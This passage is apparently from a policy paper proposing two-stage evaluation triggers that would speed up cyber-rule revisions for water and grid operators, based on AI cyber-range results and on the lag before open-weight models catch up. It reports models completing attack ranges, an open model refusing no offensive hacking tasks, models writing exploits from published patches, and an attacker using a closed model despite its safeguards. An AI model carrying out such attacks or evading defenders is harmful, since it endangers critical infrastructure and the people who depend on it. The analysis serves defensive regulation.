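Two of these figures aren't revision lags in the strict sense. The European Central Bank asked for plans without changing a requirement, and the White House may not have been responding to Microsoft's finding.

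The European Central Bank and CISA finished first because each could instruct organizations it already supervised. The nuclear commissioners could also act by order, but they took almost 20 months to decide what the order should contain. NERC needed an industry vote and then FERC's approval.

A trigger that speeds up only the drafting of a rule would not shorten the time to comply. Federal agencies now have 180 days, and grid operators have at least 28 months under CIP-003-11.

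### Warning time

Warning time is the number of months between a restricted model showing an ability and open-weight models matching it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated this gap at six to seven months for cyber. The best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached that much earlier. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, including GLM-5.2.

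CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models, but its safeguards offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Given a warning time of six to seven months, the federal patching rule arrived one or two months late. The lag was about six times the warning time for the nuclear plants, and it will be more than ten times the warning time for CIP-003-11, the American grid rule. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. That period ends only four months after the earliest compliance date for CIP-003-11.

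#### What the comparison assumes

The comparison assumes one average gap applies to every ability. Epoch AI's figure comes from an index of many benchmarks, and the gap on a particular test can be shorter. Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones by July 2026, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by a closed model, though Kimi K3 succeeded less often.

It also assumes that attackers wait for open models. The intruder at the Monterrey water utility used Anthropic's Claude, a closed model. Once a closed model is released, defenders have no warning time against attackers who can get around its safeguards. The warning time also starts before the public hears about an ability. Both models that solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, were on the market by November, but AISI did not publish the result until December 1.

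AI can already do one task that matters to patching rules, so it is too late to revise those rules in advance. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before the updates reached users. An agency that installs each patch on the day it arrives would still be exposed to an attacker who reads the fix first.

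The lags aren't perfectly comparable, because the evidence was a real attack in 2001, an analysis in 2022 and a model announcement in April 2026. A compliance date also only approximates when security improves, since some operators act early and others miss the deadline. These problems matter for close cases like CISA's, but they make little difference to a lag of six years.

### Published proposals

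By June 2026, confusion over how to measure AI risk was slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Several published proposals would set the measure in advance, though most would bind AI developers.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defends thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Belfield concedes that thresholds based on capabilities would be more direct, but points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. A developer whose planned training run exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government beforehand, and later perhaps submit a risk assessment. Eventually, regulators could use independent tests to decide whether to allow a model's release. If the results were unsatisfactory, regulators could demand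 more tests or stronger safeguards.

Advance notice would help a standards body too, because the largest models take months to train and a committee told at the start of a training run could use that time to prepare. But the computing power used in training is a poor guide to what a model could do to a pump station. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, found that performance also rises with the computing power a model uses during the attack. The relationship is log-linear, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A threshold therefore has to state how much computing power the model can use during the test, or the same model could pass or fail depending on how much the tester allowed.

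Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) comes closer to proposing a trigger for operators. It calls for putting critical infrastructure on a "binding readiness clock" and measuring AI capability continuously. It also argues that testers should rate the whole attacking system, including the model's tools and the software that runs it. This is sensible because attackers will not limit themselves to a tester's simple agent program.

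Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, gives a reason to focus on operators. If open models are only months behind closed ones, restricting closed models can delay attackers' access to the same capabilities but can't prevent it. The week Uren wrote this, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organizations to prepare.

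Other proposals schedule reviews by date instead of tying them to a test result. James Diggans wants to repeat the DNA screening study every six months, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants a review of the DNA rules every two years, and Tammer Haddad asked FERC for periodic reviews of threat models. IEC already issues interim standards, called publicly available specifications, which lapse after four years. A fixed date is simpler than a trigger, is harder to manipulate, and works when no test exists. But a scheduled review can close just before an important result. A sector body would do best to schedule regular reviews and use a trigger to bring the next one forward.

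### The parts of a trigger

The federal patching rule already works somewhat like a trigger for individual flaws, since a new entry in CISA's data can shorten a deadline without a new directive. A trigger based on evaluations would work in a similar way, but would apply to a whole requirement.

Suppose a water regulator bases a two-stage trigger on evaluation results from a cyber range like Cooling Tower. The alert stage sets off a warning and a review, and the control stage can impose a requirement.

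| Part | Alert stage | Control stage |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Complete runs of an industrial range without defenders, 100 million tokens per run | Complete runs of an industrial range with active defenders, 100 million tokens per run |
| Threshold | 1 success in 10 runs | 8 successes in 40 runs, in two separate tests |
| Who certifies the result | One government institute | Two institutes, each using its own version of the range |
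| Who must act | The national cyber agency and the water regulator | The water regulator |
| What they must do | Issue an alert within 7 days and reopen the sector's risk assessment within 60 | Decide within 30 days whether to apply a prepared control, publish the reasons, and start an ordinary revision |
| When it lapses | After 12 months, unless another model passes | After 24 months, unless the regulator adopts a permanent rule |

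One success is enough for the alert stage because an attacker who faces no defenders can try again. The success rate per run matters much more in the control stage, where an attacker who fails may not get another attempt.

#### The prepared control

A prepared control is a requirement that the regulator drafts, estimates the cost of and puts out for comment in advance, but that stays inactive until the trigger applies. It could require companies like the hypothetical water company to use individual accounts and a second login check for all remote access, and to disconnect any internet link they don't need. These measures don't depend on patching a flaw before attackers exploit it or on replacing old controllers.

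If the institutes take 45 days to run the tests with defenders, the regulator uses its full 30 days and companies get 105 days to comply, the process takes 180 days, just within a warning time of six to seven months. If the warning time for that ability is only four months, operators will be two months late, but the process will still be shorter than the invented company's original revision lag of three years.

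#### Active defenders

Testers have to set the defenders' strength in advance, because a model that fails against a bank's security team might succeed against a small utility's. For the water regulator, the defenders could be two people who see the alarms a typical company would see and can disconnect any machine. A run would count as a success only if the model disrupted the simulated process before the defenders stopped the attack.

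Computing costs wouldn't be an obstacle. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that rate, the 80 runs in the control stage would cost about $13,400. But two people watching every run would spend roughly 2,460 hours in total, or about six weeks of work for ten people. A program that disconnects machines according to fixed rules would be cheaper and easier to repeat, though also easier for a model to get around. Testers could use the program for most runs and have people watch the rest.

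### What three successes in ten do to false alarms

AISI's May 2026 result on Cooling Tower, three successes in ten runs, shows why the control stage needs so many more. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty around a success rate, uses the observed rate s, the number of runs n, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For s = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is (0.49 ± 0.34) / 1.38, or about 11% to 60%. With 12 successes in 40 runs, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 18% to 45%.

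Suppose the regulator can tolerate a model that succeeds against defenders 10% of the time but wants to act on one that succeeds 30% of the time. A false alarm occurs when a model with a true rate of 10% reaches the threshold by luck. If the threshold is three successes in ten, the chance of this is

1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) = 0.07,

where the numbers in parentheses are the chances of zero, one and two successes. The same calculation gives the chance that a model reaches each possible threshold.

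| True success rate | 3 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 in two separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 32% | 56% | 32% |
| 30% | 62% | 94% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The 7% chance of a false alarm applies to each model, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises as testers examine more models. If they test ten models a year, each with a true rate of 10%, that chance is 52% with the ten-run threshold, 35% with 8 of 40, and 2% when two institutes must both reach 8 of 40. The ten-run threshold also misses 38% of the models that the regulator wants to act on, compared with 11% for the two-institute test.

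More runs on one range reduce the uncertainty only about a model's performance on that range. If the range has an unusual weakness, 40 runs could give a precise success rate that mostly reflects how often the model exploits it. This is the main reason for having each institute build its own version, with different controllers and network layouts. The table is based on both versions being equally difficult, so a model that did well on only one would pass the double test less often than the table shows.

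### How the trigger would have worked in 2026

The alert stage would have applied in May, when AISI reported the first completed runs of Cooling Tower. Water companies would have received an alert within a week, and the regulator would have reopened its risk assessment by July. Claude Mythos 5 failed on the same range in June, but that wouldn't have canceled the alert, because the earlier model could still complete it.

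The control stage could not have applied, since no institute had published results from an industrial range with active defenders. Zero Energy, probably the most alarming test of the year, would not have counted because it simulates a research company's office network and nobody responds to the intruder. Its results were statistically strong enough. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, which makes a true success rate below about 76% unlikely, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished.

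A water regulator would still want to know about this result, because Mythos Preview had first got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower. Zero Energy suggests that newer models would get through such sections more easily. The trigger should therefore let a certifying institute refer any other important result to the regulator, which would have to reply publicly within 30 days.

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organizations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely out of date, according to KBY Technologies. The NCSC also asked them to patch internet-facing systems within hours and said it expected open models to reach similar ability during 2027. It already understood the test because it had helped to review the range's security design. But no operator had a deadline for a new risk analysis, and a trigger would have set one.

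AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. If a regulator names a single range in a trigger, that range may be obsolete before the trigger takes effect. A safer trigger would define the kind of range and let the institutes update the details each year.

### Objections and replies

Critics of triggers can fairly call the scores poor proxies for attacks on real infrastructure. Zorz lists AISI's own caveats about Zero Energy. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked one of the standard Windows protections for login details. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended. But AISI says that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, so the scores may overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. A weak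 proxy is good enough to reopen a risk assessment, which takes a sector some staff time, but not to impose new spending, so the control stage adds defenders and a second institute.

Developers can influence tests because they decide which models the institutes see before release. Anthropic, for example, declined to provide Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers may also want a high score as proof of progress or a low one to avoid regulation. Institutes can test released models without the developer's help, although safeguards may then hide what the model can do. Open-weight models can be tested without the developer's help or interference from safeguards, but by then it is too late for advance warning. The best rule is probably to keep an existing alert in force while a developer withholds a successor to the model that caused it, so that the developer gains nothing by refusing.

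If a trigger had relied on AISI alone, there might have been no one to certify results during the pause after its August 2026 incident, when AISI was tightening internet access and introducing real-time monitoring. Approving several institutes would help, though few organizations can currently do this work.

Classified results create a legal and political problem, since operators can't challenge evidence they can't see, and a court may want to know why a regulator acted. The simplest solution is to base the control stage on unclassified tests and use classified results only for private warnings. The institutes could publish the success rate, the budget and the defenders' strength without revealing how the model got in. Companies would also have had a chance to comment on the control before it applied. If the only evidence of a new ability were classified, this approach would not help, and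 the regulator would have to use its ordinary emergency powers, if it has any.

Frequent changes could overwhelm operators, whose constraints, according to Thapa and colleagues, include continuous operation, old equipment, short testing windows and too few skilled staff. If a regulator set a threshold at every doubling in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling implies two or three triggers a year. Thresholds at every tenfold increase would trigger revisions about 16 months apart, or 27 months apart at the older rate of eight months per doubling. The regulator could also limit itself to one prepared control every two years. False alarms would make operators less willing to respond. The Record reported in April that some researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, had cautioned against overstating the immediate threat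 from Mythos Preview, since earlier generations of AI tools had brought similar warnings.

A more basic objection is that familiar controls already stop most AI-enabled attacks, so regulators should enforce those and ignore the scores. The evidence for this is good. The NCSC acknowledged that its December advice wasn't new and thought the networks most at risk were those that fall short of its existing security schemes. But many operators haven't adopted these controls, and a trigger can make one of them compulsory sooner, such as the ordinary second login check prepared in the water example. Basic controls may also become insufficient, since Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and the models still got through. A regulator would then need the ordinary revision as well.

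Finally, agencies may lack the power to let outside testers make decisions. American agencies can generally rely on outsiders for facts and advice, but they need authority from Congress to let them decide. Under this trigger, the institutes certify a fact and the regulator makes the decision. A reluctant regulator could refuse every time, but it would have to publish its reasons, which legislators and courts could examine.

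For the American grid, FERC could order NERC to propose a standard with two compliance dates, for example 24 months after approval, or 12 months if FERC finds that a stated test result has occurred. The industry would vote on both dates at the outset, so operators would know that they might have only a year.
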